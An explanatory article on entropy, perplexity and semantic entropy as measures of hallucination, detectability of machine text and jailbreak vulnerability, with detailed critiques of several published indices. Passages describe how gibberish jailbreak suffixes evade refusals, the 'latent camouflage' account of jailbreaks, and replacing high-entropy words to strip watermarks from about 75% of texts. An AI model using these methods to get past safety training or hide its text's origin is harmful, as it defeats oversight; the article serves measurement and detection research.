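# Entropy-based measures of hallucination, detectability and adversarial vulnerability in AI models

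## Entropy and the three properties it is used to measure

Entropy measures how spread out a probability distribution is. It is zero when one outcome has all the probability and highest when all outcomes are equally likely. Claude Shannon introduced it in 1948 in a theory of communication, where it sets the limit on how far a sender can compress a message. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, compute a probability distribution for every word they output, so anyone who can see those probabilities can compute their entropy. Researchers use entropy to estimate when a model's answer is likely to be invented (hallucination), how easily a reader or a program can tell its text from human writing (detectability), and whether someone is attacking the model or could do so successfully (adversarial vulnerability).

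The three uses of entropy apply the same calculation to different distributions and otherwise have little in common. A value that is a warning sign in one use can be reassuring in another.

### How a language model produces its next token

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns a score called a logit to every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their sum. The software then picks one token, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

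Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, so repeated runs give the same text. Most systems instead sample, drawing each token at random in proportion to its probability, so repeated runs differ. The software divides every logit by a setting called temperature (τ) before applying softmax, and a higher τ makes less probable tokens more likely to be drawn. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) works through the fragment "So long and thanks for" with a vocabulary of four tokens, whose logits are 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5. The table below gives the book's probabilities, and the entropies in the last column are calculated from the same logits.

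| Temperature | "all" | "the" | "your" | "that" | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0.19 |
| 0.5 | 0.59 | 0.32 | 0.07 | 0.02 | 0.93 |
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.33 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 1.21 |
| 10 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.23 | 1.38 |

The entropy varies sevenfold across the rows, even though the model and the fragment are the same in each. An entropy figure therefore means little without the temperature. Someone who can read the logits can compute the entropy at τ = 1, whatever setting produced the text, but someone who has only sampled answers cannot, because the temperature has already shaped them. Pesaranghader and Li (2026) warn in *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* that too much diversity in the sampling inflates the entropy and too little hides real inconsistencies.

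### Surprisal, entropy, cross-entropy and perplexity

The surprisal of an outcome with probability p is −log p. It is zero when the outcome is certain and grows without limit as p approaches zero. Surprisal is in nats if the logarithm is natural and in bits if it is base 2; one bit is about 0.693 nats.

Entropy is the average surprisal, with each outcome weighted by its own probability:

H = −Σ p log p

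If a model gives three tokens the probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, their surprisals are 0.36, 1.61 and 2.30 nats. The entropy is the probability-weighted average of these surprisals, 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 0.80 nats. If the three tokens were equally likely, the entropy would be 1.10 nats, the maximum for three outcomes.

Token entropy is calculated from the whole distribution at a position, so it is the same whichever token comes next. Surprisal, which is easily confused with it, depends on the probability of the token that actually appears. If the least likely token in the example is drawn, its surprisal is 2.30 nats, although the entropy at that position is only 0.80 nats.

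Cross-entropy is the average surprisal, −Σ p log q, when outcomes follow a distribution p but a model assigns them probabilities q. If the true probabilities are again 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the model treats the three tokens as equally likely, its cross-entropy is 1.10 nats, against 0.80 for a model with the right probabilities. The extra 0.30 comes from using the wrong distribution, and no model can get below the entropy of p. The true distribution of English is unknown, so practitioners take a real text and average the model's surprisal over its tokens. Pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, reduces this average over an enormous body of text.

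Perplexity is the exponential of that average. Consider a text of four tokens to which a model gave the probabilities 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.125. The surprisals are 1, 2, 1 and 3 bits, the average is 1.75 bits, and 2 to the power 1.75 is 3.36. The result is the same in nats, where the average is 1.213 and e to that power is 3.36. On average, the model predicted the text about as well as if it had faced 3.36 equally likely tokens at each step. Perplexity depends on both the text and the model, so a value is meaningless without the name of the model that did the scoring. Jurafsky and Martin add that perplexities are hard to compare between models that split text into tokens differently.

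### Hallucination

Hallucination here means a plausible output that is false or unsupported. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the true date is in autumn.

They give two reasons for this. First, birthdays follow no pattern, so a model cannot work out one that its training data barely covers. If 20% of the birthdays in the data appear exactly once, they expect a model just after pretraining to hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts. Second, most of the tests developers use to compare models give no credit for "I don't know", so guessing is the better strategy. The model therefore gives a definite date, with no sign of doubt in the text.

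A model's uncertainty may still be visible in the distribution over its answers. A model with no information about a birthday, spreading its probability evenly over 365 dates, would have an entropy of 5.90 nats. A model that had learned the date would have an entropy near zero. High entropy is therefore a reasonable warning of hallucination, but only for errors that come with a spread-out distribution. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, call these errors confabulations, which they define as answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that they change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. For example, when asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model sometimes named the right variant of the KRAS protein and sometimes a wrong one, under identical instructions. Farquhar and colleagues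 exclude misconceptions that a model has learned from bad data and repeats every time. In those cases the distribution peaks sharply at a wrong answer, so entropy stays low.

Papers define these terms differently. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) use "confabulation" for an error that persists through every rewording, instruction and decoding setting they try, which is nearly the opposite of Farquhar and colleagues' meaning. They also reserve "hallucination" for wrong answers that express no uncertainty, a definition used by only 35% of the 91 papers they audited. Two hallucination scores may therefore disagree simply because researchers counted different errors. Below, "confabulation" has Farquhar and colleagues' meaning.

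### Detectability

Detectability is how well someone can tell a model's text from human writing. Geng and Poibeau (2025), in *On the Detectability of LLM-Generated Text*, object that "LLM-generated text" has no precise definition. A model may translate or polish a human draft, and a human may rewrite a model's output, but detectors mostly learn from text produced by the most common and direct prompts. Any figure for detectability therefore applies to a particular model used in a particular way.

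Machine text may be detectable because sampling favours probable tokens, and a second model trained on similar material tends to assign high probability to the same tokens. *Detecting the Machine* (2026), a benchmark of detectors, attributes this effect to the overlap in training data and reports that the older open models GPT-2 and GPT-Neo assign systematically lower perplexity to machine text than to human text. *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026) reports that, on 200 samples, GPT-2 perplexity averaged 30.2 for machine text and 40.0 for human text. The spreads around those averages were about 12 and 19 points, so any threshold must misclassify many individual texts.

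Measured by compression, the machine text in the same samples was less predictable than the human text. The program gzip reduced it to 0.587 of its original size, against 0.541 for the human text. The researchers suggest that models choose safe continuations while drawing on a wider vocabulary. The evidence supports the claim that machine text has low perplexity under a reference model, but not the broader, common claim that it is "low-entropy".

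### Adversarial vulnerability

Adversarial vulnerability is how easily a deliberately designed input makes a model misbehave. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) sets out a taxonomy of attacks and defences from NIST, the US standards institute. The best-known attack on language models is the jailbreak, a prompt designed to make a model produce output that its safety training should prevent. Vulnerability is usually measured by the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts that produce the forbidden behaviour and does not involve entropy.

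Entropy-based measures can help detect attacks that use improbable text. Some automated methods search for a string of tokens that will break a model's refusal, without requiring the string to be readable. The result often looks like gibberish, and a language model gives its tokens very low probabilities, which sharply raises the prompt's perplexity. A fluent, ordinary-looking request from an attacker does not have this effect. High perplexity suggests that someone may be attempting an attack, but it does not show whether the model would give way.

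### Which direction counts as a warning

| Purpose | Whose probabilities | Probabilities of what | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding hallucinations | The answering model's | Its next token, or its possible answers | High entropy is a warning |
| Finding machine text | A reference model's | The tokens of a finished text | Low perplexity suggests a machine |
| Finding some attacks | A reference model's, or the target's own | The tokens of the incoming prompt | High perplexity is suspicious |

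A single "entropy score" for all three properties would be incoherent. A chatbot's fluent, confident answer looks safe by the first row and machine-written by the second, and both readings may be correct.

### Lack of knowledge and freedom of choice

Even when entropy is used to measure hallucination, it can be high simply because English permits several continuations. For the fragment "So long and thanks for", the entropy at τ = 1 was 1.21 nats, and none of the four continuations is an error.

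Statisticians separate epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of knowledge, from aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from variability in the task or data. More or better training data can reduce epistemic uncertainty, as *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025) explains, but cannot remove aleatoric uncertainty. *Uncertainty as Feature Gaps* (2025) explains that a model that lacks the answer tends towards a flatter distribution, but a model that has it may also vary its responses because the question is ambiguous or has several right answers.

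Entropy alone cannot distinguish a model choosing among several correct answers from one that is guessing. If a model were asked to name a prime number below 20 and picked evenly among the eight correct answers, it would have an entropy of 2.08 nats and never be wrong. A model guessing evenly among eight candidates for an unfamiliar fact would have the same entropy but be wrong at least seven times in eight.

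Semantic entropy deals with part of this problem by measuring entropy over groups of sampled answers that share a meaning, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" don't count as disagreement. It doesn't help with the primes, which differ in meaning but are all correct. Short factual questions with one right answer avoid most of the problem, but results from them may not carry over to open-ended questions. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026) calls the two-way split too crude for language models, partly because the wording of the prompt adds variation that can be confused with the model's lack of knowledge.

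### What a score describes, and what access it needs

A score can describe a model, a prompt or an answer. Average entropy over a fixed set of questions describes a model, as do the named indices that rank models. The entropy of a model's answers to one question describes that prompt for that model. The perplexity of one finished response describes an answer. Using a score from one level to draw conclusions about another can be misleading. Suppose one model has an entropy of 0.5 nats on every question, and another has zero on half the questions and 1.0 nats on the rest. Their averages are identical, but only the second model's entropy helps to choose which questions to check.

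What anyone can compute depends on access, which comes in three levels:

- **Text only.** The user samples several answers and counts how often each occurs. Pesaranghader and Li give the case of five answers, four of which agree and one of which contradicts them; the entropy is 0.50 nats. The estimate has a ceiling, since ten samples can never show more than 2.30 nats, far short of the 5.90 for an unknown birthday. That is enough to reveal disagreement but not its full extent.
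- **Token probabilities.** One run then yields the perplexity of an answer, and the entropy at each position if the full distribution is available. A service that returns only the few most probable tokens allows an approximation. Providers change what they expose: Farquhar and colleagues had to work from text alone with GPT-4, which began to give out probabilities later.
- **Internal activations.** These are the numbers that pass between a model's layers, and reading them normally requires a copy of the model. With them a researcher can train a probe, a small classifier that predicts, say, whether an answer is correct. A probe may do the same job as an entropy score without computing any entropy.

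A user who has only the text can also run it through a different, open model and use that model's probabilities. Detectors of machine-written text routinely do this because they seldom have access to the model that wrote it. For detecting hallucination, these probabilities are a poor substitute for the original model's, because they measure the second model's uncertainty and the two models may have learned different things.

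### AUROC

Researchers usually judge a score for prompts or answers by its AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. At each threshold, the curve plots the share of bad cases caught against the share of good cases wrongly flagged. The area under it is the probability that the score ranks a random bad case above a random good one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Suppose three wrong answers have entropies of 1.4, 0.9 and 0.3, and four right answers have 0.7, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. That makes twelve pairs of one wrong and one right answer. The wrong answers at 1.4 and 0.9 each have higher entropy than all four right ones, which gives eight correctly ordered pairs. The wrong answer at 0.3 adds two more, so the AUROC is 10/12, or 0.83. (A tie would count as half a pair.) The AUROC depends only on the order of the entropies, so doubling them all would leave it unchanged,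 and it does not provide a threshold for flagging an answer.

An AUROC well below 0.5 means that the score is informative but ranks cases in reverse. In *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification*, the detector Binoculars, which computes a ratio of perplexities, had an AUROC of 0.217; reversing its ranking would give 0.783. An analyst should first determine the direction on separate data, because an uninformative score with an AUROC of 0.45 by chance would also rise to 0.55 when reversed. Performance can also vary with the model that wrote the text. Geng and Poibeau cite a test in which Binoculars reached at least 0.88 on text from several models but 0.55 on text from Claude.

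## Ranking whole models with an index

An index gives each model a single number, so a buyer or regulator can compare models without looking at particular prompts or answers. The computer scientist Amitava Das and colleagues have proposed an index for each of the three properties, and a later paper adapted the first of these to Hindi. Only the Hindi version includes Shannon's entropy in its formula.

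| Index | Calculated from | Entropy in the formula? | A high score means |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Detectability Index (2023) | Perplexity and burstiness of a model's text | No | Harder to detect |
| Hindi AI Detectability Index (2024) | Divergence between machine and human word use | Yes | Harder to detect |
| Hallucination Vulnerability Index (2023) | False sentences counted by annotators | No | More hallucination |
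| Adversarial Vulnerability Quality Index (2025) | Distances between groups of activations | No | Easier to attack |

Das and colleagues have also spoken of merging the three scores into a "Civilising Index". The papers that define the indices give no formula for this, and a sensible one would be hard to write. Each index runs from 0 to 100, but its scale depends on which models are ranked, so a 60 on one index has no fixed relation to a 60 on another. The two indices from 2023 cover the same 15 models, but only GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 clearly reappear among the 21 models in the 2025 ranking.

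The 2023 rankings are outdated because they cover models such as GPT-2 and T5, but their formulas still matter to anyone considering reusing them.

### The AI Detectability Index

Chakraborty, Tonmoy and colleagues (2023), in *Counter Turing Test (CT²)*, started from 100,000 tweets by the New York Times, each linking to an article written by a person. They gave the tweets to 15 models as prompts and compared the output with the articles. They measured perplexity, both overall and sentence by sentence, and burstiness, which they define as

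b = (σ/m − 1) / (σ/m + 1)

where m is the average length of what they call language spans and σ is the standard deviation. The result is near −1 for very regular text and near 1 for very irregular text. The hypothesis, which they took from the detector GPTZero, was that human writing would score higher on both measures.

The index combines perplexity and burstiness. For each text, the calculation takes the change in log-probability from one sentence to the next, subtracts a reference value derived from human writing, and divides by one minus the average human perplexity. It treats burstiness in a similar way, using blocks of three sentences. It then multiplies each result by a "damping factor", adds them together, averages over all the texts and rescales the totals.

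Dividing by one minus an average makes sense for a quantity between 0 and 1, but the average human perplexity in the GPT-4 comparison is 38.1, so the divisor is −37.1. The paper does not describe rescaling the perplexities first. Without rescaling, the perplexity term changes sign and becomes tiny compared with the burstiness term, whose divisor is 1.4.

The table gives results for six of the models, with the group in which the index placed each one.

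| Model | Perplexity, human | Perplexity, machine | "Entropy", human | "Entropy", machine | Bootstrap p | Group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 38.1 | 35.5 | 4.22 | 3.88 | 0.49 | Nearly undetectable |
| GPT-3.5 | 43.2 | 39.9 | 3.42 | 3.20 | 0.51 | Nearly undetectable |
| LLaMA | 83.8 | 75.4 | 4.66 | 3.30 | 0.50 | Nearly undetectable |
| GPT-2 | 143.2 | 76.3 | 5.36 | 4.77 | 0.52 | Nearly undetectable |
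| XLNet | 106.8 | 104.1 | 8.38 | 9.71 | 0.53 | Hard to detect |
| T5 | 122.8 | 110.4 | 7.88 | 8.76 | 0.53 | Detectable |

The groups don't match the models' perplexities. GPT-2 has the widest perplexity gap between human and machine text of all 15 models, yet it is in the same group as GPT-4. T5 has a much smaller gap but is classed as detectable.

The burstiness results fit the authors' conclusions no better. All 15 models scored higher than the human writers, the opposite of the hypothesized result. GPT-4 averaged 0.39 against −0.40 for the human text, a difference of more than two standard deviations. GPT-2 was much closer, at −0.22 against −0.30. Chakraborty and colleagues nevertheless conclude that larger models resemble humans in burstiness, based on the spread of the scores rather than the averages.

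If the paper's formula was used, the "entropy" columns do not contain Shannon's entropy. The formula adds up the absolute differences in perplexity between neighbouring sentences and takes the logarithm of the total. Suppose one text has sentence perplexities of 20, 40, 20 and 40, and another has 20, 20, 40 and 40. Shannon's entropy is 0.69 nats for both, because half the values in each text are 20 and half are 40. The differences add up to 60 in the first text and 20 in the second, so the formula gives 4.09 and 3.00. It therefore measures how abruptly perplexity changes from sentence to sentence, and its result also grows with the length of the text. Elsewhere, the paper describes entropy in the usual way, as average surprise, so it is unclear which calculation produced the figures.

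The formula for perplexity also contains a mistake. It takes logarithms in base 2 but raises e, not 2, to the power of the average. For the four-token text in the previous section, with an average surprisal of 1.75 bits, that would give 5.75 instead of 3.36.

The p-values for the difference between human and machine text come from the bootstrap, which resamples the data many times to estimate how much a result could vary by chance. Values above 0.05 are treated as showing no significant difference. The reported value for GPT-2 is 0.52, but the averages are 143 and 76, with standard deviations of 61 and 67. Even with only 100 texts on each side, that gap would be more than seven standard errors wide, and p would be practically zero.

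All 45 p-values in the paper, covering three measures and 15 models, lie between 0.48 and 0.57. If human and machine text did not differ, the p-values would spread from 0 to 1. This clustering could come from mistakenly resampling the observed difference and counting how often the result exceeds that same difference, which happens about half the time whatever the data. The p-values are therefore not evidence that text from GPT-4 or any other model is indistinguishable from human writing.

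The human averages are also doubtful because 11 of the 15 end in .839, from 46.839 for OPT, 48.839 for GPT-3 and 51.839 for Vicuna up to 122.839, which appears five times. Separate measurements would not normally share the same decimals, so the averages are a poor basis for ranking models until someone explains the pattern.

The paper first calculates the index for every model with both damping factors set to 0.5. It then takes the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the 15 results and recalculates each model's index with factors of μ ± rank × σ. It does not specify when to add and when to subtract.

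For example, four models might have first-round scores of 40, 50, 51 and 60. With the plus sign, ranks counted from the lowest score upwards, and a final rescaling that gives the lowest model 0 and the highest 100, the middle two finish at 38 and 56. Rescaling alone would have put them at 50 and 55. The nearly tied pair ends up 18 points apart because one model is a rank above the other. If a fifth model with a first-round score of 90 joins, the same two fall to 16 and 26, although their text has not changed. A score on this index therefore means little without the full list of models in the ranking.

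### Why the Hindi version dropped perplexity and burstiness

Chakraborty and colleagues built the index on perplexity and burstiness, although they had concluded that both were unreliable signs of machine text. They argued that other detection methods derive from the same two quantities. Kavathekar, Rani and colleagues (2024), again including Das, dropped both when they adapted the index to Hindi in *Counter Turing Test (CT²)*. The perplexities of Hindi articles by GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Google's Bard were almost identical to those of human articles, so an index built on perplexity would have shown almost no difference between them.

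They replaced the two measures with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares two probability distributions P and Q. It is the entropy of their average, minus the average of their entropies:

JSD = H(½P + ½Q) − ½H(P) − ½H(Q)

The Jensen–Shannon divergence between two distributions is zero when they are identical and 0.69 nats when they have no outcome in common. Suppose P gives probability 0.5 each to the first and second of three words, and Q gives 0.5 each to the first and third. Each has an entropy of 0.69 nats and their average has an entropy of 1.04, so the divergence is the difference, 0.35. The researchers had first tried the better-known Kullback–Leibler divergence, but it becomes infinite when one distribution gives zero probability to something that the other allows, which happens constantly with words.

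They pair a human article with a machine article on the same headline and list the words that appear in both. For each shared word, they count the other words that occur in the same sentences and turn the counts into one distribution per article. They average the divergence between the two distributions over all shared words and article pairs, then rescale the results to run from 0 to 100.

The direction of the published formula looks wrong. A large divergence means a model's word use is unlike a person's, which should make its text easier to detect. The authors' rescaling steps keep the models in the same order, so the least human-like model would get the highest score. But they state that a high score means the text is hard to detect. Anyone reusing the formula would have to reverse it.

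The results also conflict with a more direct test in the same paper. The index places GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Bard and Google's small Gemma models in a "nearly undetectable" group, partly because the competition was weak. The researchers had already rejected 21 of the 26 models on the scale because they mostly produced gibberish, English or nothing at all when asked for Hindi news. J-Guard, a classifier designed for news articles, distinguished GPT-4's Hindi articles from human ones with 98% to 99% accuracy, so text that resembles human writing on one statistic can still be detectable by other means. However, J-Guard's performance fell when the researchers trained it on one news source and tested it on another.

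### The Hallucination Vulnerability Index

Rawte, Chakraborty and colleagues (2023), in *The Troubling Emergence of Hallucination in Large Language Models*, collected 5,000 passages from each of the same 15 models. Half the prompts were New York Times tweets, which they treated as true, and half were false claims from the fact-checking site PolitiFact. Workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk gave each sentence four labels. The index is calculated from counts of these labels and does not use entropy.

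The labels distinguish "factual mirage", an error after a true prompt, from "silver lining", an error that elaborates on a false one. Each kind has a minor form ("intrinsic") and a serious form ("extrinsic"). In one serious factual mirage, a model wrote that the Eiffel Tower was opened to mark the centenary of the "European Civil War", when it marked the centenary of the French Revolution. Invented quotations were the most common of the six categories. The paper reports 129,000 labelled sentences, but the correct total is about 113,000, because the total for one column of its table is exactly double the sum of the entries.

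The formula subtracts the number of serious factual mirages from the number of hallucinated sentences, then multiplies the result by one minus the proportion of serious factual mirages, plus a damping factor. It repeats this calculation for serious silver linings, adds the two results, divides the sum by twice the total number of sentences and multiplies by 100.

This rewards serious errors. Suppose two models each produce 1,000 sentences, 100 of them hallucinated, and set the damping factors to zero. If all of the first model's errors are minor, its index is 10. If all of the second model's errors are serious, half of them mirages and half silver linings, its index is 4.75 when the proportions are calculated over all sentences. The authors intended the opposite. They write that they left out minor errors because such errors matter less.

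The index uses the same rank-based damping factors as the AI Detectability Index, so its scores depend on which other models are in the ranking. Every new model needs a new round of human labelling, so only the arithmetic is automatic, although Rawte and colleagues describe the index as "auto-computable", in contrast to scores that people assign by hand.

### Replacing high-entropy words

The same paper also uses entropy to repair hallucinated text. One small open model finds high-entropy words, where its predictions are most uncertain, and a second model replaces them. Both are models such as BERT that learn by filling in blanks. Neighbouring high-entropy words are replaced as a unit.

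The paper tested all 16 pairings of four such models on text from GPT-3. The largest reported drop in hallucination, 10.66, came from using ALBERT to find the words and DistilRoBERTa to replace them. With the roles reversed, the drop was 2.02, and the smallest drop for any pair was 1.70. The results table gives no unit, so 10.66 could be percentage points or points on the index. The paper recommends a replacement model with a low Hallucination Vulnerability Index, but its ranking includes none of the four models it tested.

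The method's weakness is that entropy may be high because many words would fit, not because the model is wrong. Chakraborty and colleagues give the example "I saw a ___ last night", for which a model's leading guesses were "ghost" at 0.096, "UFO" at 0.083 and "vampire" at 0.045. Names, places and numbers are often hard to guess from context, and they carry much of the information in a factual sentence, whether it is true or false.

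The example that Rawte and colleagues give of a successful repair also loses accurate information. The original passage, about the American position on the war in Ukraine, wrongly named Barack Obama as president and quoted a "Paul Altman" at the White House. The repair removes both names, but it also removes the United States, Ukraine and the true reference to the annexation of Crimea. The passage now describes a government that "would not deploy troops to unknown" and has condemned "Russia in country". It still claims that America was withholding financial help, and it replaces a list of military aid with "administrative, technical, and legal" resources, which the original did not mention.

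This vagueness is partly deliberate, since the researchers suggest using less concrete words to avoid hallucination. Doing so will reduce the number of false sentences, because a sentence without names or dates has little in it that can be wrong. A fair test would also count how many true statements survive. The researchers found that the method worked mainly on simple errors, such as acronyms and numbers. For complex errors, they preferred to check each sentence against Google search results, and flagged 26% of sentences for rewriting.

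Chakraborty and colleagues used the same procedure to remove watermarks, which are hidden statistical patterns in a model's choice of words that identify text as machine-written. Watermarks are easiest to insert at high-entropy words, where several choices would fit. Replacing those words removed one type of watermark from about 75% of texts by the model OPT, and the best pair of models was again ALBERT and DistilRoBERTa. Using the method to repair hallucinations in watermarked text therefore risks erasing the watermark.

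### The Adversarial Vulnerability Quality Index

In *AdversariaL attacK sAfety aLIgnment*, Khanna, Kumar and colleagues (2025) rank 21 models by the geometry of their internal activations. They argue that jailbreaks work by "latent camouflage", in which the model's activations during a jailbreak lie close to those during harmless exchanges, so its safety training does not produce a refusal. If so, an index of how well a model separates the two kinds of activations should show how vulnerable it is.

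The calculation uses three groups of prompts and responses, labelled safe, unsafe and jailbreak. For each example, it averages the activations across the model's layers, using learned weights, to get a single point in a space of many dimensions. The separation of two groups, DBS, is the distance between their centres divided by the sum of their average spreads. The Dunn index, DI, is the smallest distance between any two of the three centres divided by the diameter of the widest group. The raw score is

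AVQI = ½ [1/DBS(safe, unsafe) + 1/DBS(safe, jailbreak)] + 1/DI

and the authors rescale it so that the lowest model gets 0 and the highest 100. No probability distribution appears anywhere in the formula.

Suppose every group has an average spread of 1 and the widest has a diameter of 4. The safe centre is 5 from the unsafe centre and only 1 from the jailbreak centre, and the unsafe and jailbreak centres are 4.5 apart. The safe group's separations from the unsafe and jailbreak groups are then 2.5 and 0.5, the Dunn index is 0.25, and the raw score is 1.2 + 4 = 5.2. If the jailbreak centre moves so that it is 5 from the safe centre and 2 from the unsafe centre, the score falls to 2.4, as it should.

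If the jailbreak group then moves closer to the unsafe group, to a distance of 0.5, the score rises to 8.4. It rises even though nothing has become less safe, because the Dunn index uses the smallest distance between any two groups, including two harmful ones. By the formula, merging those two groups completely would make the score infinite. This conflicts with the paper's aim, which is for unsafe and jailbreak examples to share a region well away from the safe one. The paper's training method, GRACE, pulls the two harmful groups together, yet the paper reports that adding this step lowered the index from 48.2 to 24.3.

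The paper also appears to be inconsistent about whether high or low DBS values are good. By definition, a high value means the groups are well separated, and an appendix accordingly describes a rise from 1.01 to 3.81 as an improvement. Yet a figure gives 0.31 for a well-separated pair whose centres are 5.16 apart, and 2.51 for an overlapping pair whose centres are 0.57 apart.

The figure probably shows the reciprocal of the index, spread divided by distance. The combined spreads would then be 0.31 × 5.16 = 1.60 and 2.51 × 0.57 = 1.43, which are similar, as expected for groups from the same model. If the figure followed the definition, they would be 16.6 and 0.23. The figure's value after GRACE training, 0.27, also has a reciprocal of 3.7, close to the 3.81 in the appendix. The paper's conclusion about which groups overlap still holds, but anyone who applied the definition to the figure's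 values would get the ranking backwards.

**Does the index predict successful attacks?** Khanna and colleagues write that high values "correlate strongly" with susceptibility to attack, but they give no correlation coefficient. The index and attack success broadly agree at the extremes, where Vicuna-1.5 scores badly on both and GPT-4 scores well. But attacks succeeded 67.4% of the time against the 8-billion-parameter Llama-3, which Khanna and colleagues single out for its strong separation, and 64.8% of the time against Vicuna-1.5, which they single out for its weak separation. These two percentages come from different tables and may rest on different sets of prompts, but they don't support a strong correlation.

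The choice of data may also confound the results, as the authors acknowledge. The safe examples are answers to exam questions from the MMLU benchmark, the unsafe ones come from a collection of toxic text, and the jailbreaks come from the authors' own set of 9,000 attack prompts. A model could separate these by topic or format without representing safety at all. A better test would use safe and harmful responses to closely matched prompts.

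The ranking includes GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Claude, which the authors accessed through their providers' public interfaces. Those interfaces do not return internal activations, and the authors do not explain how they calculated an index without them. This also casts doubt on the open models' scores, because the lowest score in the ranking sets the zero point for all the rest, and GPT-4 and GPT-4o mini are among the three models with the strongest reported geometry.

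### Ranking models by what they do

The alternative to such an index is to count how often the behaviour occurs. Khanna and colleagues also did this, running their attack prompts on all 21 models at a temperature of 0.7 and recording how often the attacks succeeded. The success rate depends on the choice of attacks, but it is easy to understand, and a model's score does not change when another model is added to the list. For detectability, the equivalent is a named detector's accuracy on a model's text, such as J-Guard's 98% to 99% on GPT-4.

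The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures hallucination with AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge in which a model may decline to answer. The firm's "hallucination rate" is the share of questions on which the model guessed, out of those it could not answer correctly.

This rate measures a model's habit of guessing, which Kalai and colleagues blame on most tests, but not how often the model is wrong overall. Suppose one model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly, guesses wrongly on 6 and declines 4, for a hallucination rate of 60%. Another answers 40 correctly, guesses wrongly on 12 and declines 48, for a rate of 20%. The second model is better at recognising what it does not know, but it has given twice as many false answers. A buyer choosing between them needs both the rate of correct answers and the hallucination rate.

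## Measuring disagreement in meaning across several answers

A user can find a model's doubtful answers by asking the same question several times and measuring how much the answers disagree. The model's hallucination rate does not show which answers are wrong. Entropy computed over the exact text of the answers is a poor measure of disagreement because it counts every change of wording as a disagreement.

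Farquhar and colleagues give the example of "Paris", "It's Paris" and "France's capital Paris". As strings, these are three different answers with an entropy of 1.10 nats. Ten phrasings of "Paris" would have an entropy of 2.30 nats, the same as ten different cities. Semantic entropy is zero for the phrasings but still 2.30 nats for the cities. Lorenz Kuhn, Yarin Gal and Sebastian Farquhar introduced the measure in *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023), and Farquhar and colleagues revised it for their 2024 study in *Nature*.

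### The calculation

The *Nature* version has five steps.

1. **Sample the answers.** Ask the model the same question ten times at temperature 1. Farquhar and colleagues restricted each token to the 50 most probable candidates, and to the smallest set of candidates holding 90% of the probability.
2. **Test pairs of answers for entailment.** One statement entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. Two answers share a meaning if each entails the other. A single direction is not enough, since "1 October 1998" entails "1998" but not the reverse. The test has to include the question, because "Paris" on its own states nothing.
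3. **Group the answers.** Take them in order and compare each with the first member of every existing group. Add it to a group that matches, or start a new one.
4. **Sum the probabilities in each group,** then divide by the total so that the groups' shares add up to 1.
5. **Take the entropy of the shares,** −Σ P(c) log P(c), where P(c) is the share of group c.

Comparing each answer only with the first member of each group saves work. Ten answers need 9 comparisons if they all agree and 45 if they all differ, and each comparison takes two entailment tests. The shortcut assumes that if A matches B and B matches C, then A matches C. Entailment models' judgments sometimes violate this assumption, so the groups may depend on the order of the answers.

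The simplest way to do step 4 is to give every sampled answer the same weight. If ten answers fall into groups of 5, 3 and 2, the shares are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the entropy is 0.35 + 0.36 + 0.32 = 1.03 nats.

| Sizes of the groups | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0 |
| 9, 1 | 0.33 |
| 5, 5 | 0.69 |
| 5, 3, 2 | 1.03 |
| 3, 2, 3, 2 | 1.37 |
| Ten groups of 1 | 2.30 |

The table also shows how grouping mistakes affect the score. If the entailment model wrongly splits the group of 5 into 3 and 2, the score rises from 1.03 to 1.37. If it instead wrongly merges the groups of 3 and 2, the score falls to 0.69. Both changes are the same size because each equals the share of answers affected (0.5) times the entropy of a 3-to-2 split (0.67).

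### Weighting the answers by their probabilities

Step 4 can use the model's token probabilities, where available, instead of counts. The probability of an answer is the product of its token probabilities, which penalises length. At 0.9 per token, a 5-token answer has a probability of 0.59 and a 20-token answer has 0.12. Farquhar and colleagues therefore average the log-probabilities over the tokens, which gives both answers 0.9. They found that this helped in early experiments but acknowledge that it has little theoretical justification. The resulting numbers are not true probabilities and can add up to more than 1, so step 4 rescales them.

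Discrete semantic entropy, the version that only counts answers, works with text alone. It performed about as well as the weighted version in the paper's experiments.

For a single question, however, the two versions can give very different values. Vipulanandan, Premaratne and Sarkar (2026), in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification of Hallucinations in LLMs*, asked a model ten times which oil producer is a close ally of the United States. It answered "Saudi Arabia" five times and Russia, Iran, Kuwait, Qatar and Iraq once each. By counting, the entropy is 1.50 nats. The model gave "Saudi Arabia" a probability of 0.58 and each of the others between 0.02 and 0.12. The researchers added up these probabilities over all ten samples, so 0.58 went into the sum five times. That raised Saudi Arabia's share to 0.89 and lowered the entropy to 0.52 nats. (They print 0.22, because they use base-10 logarithms.)

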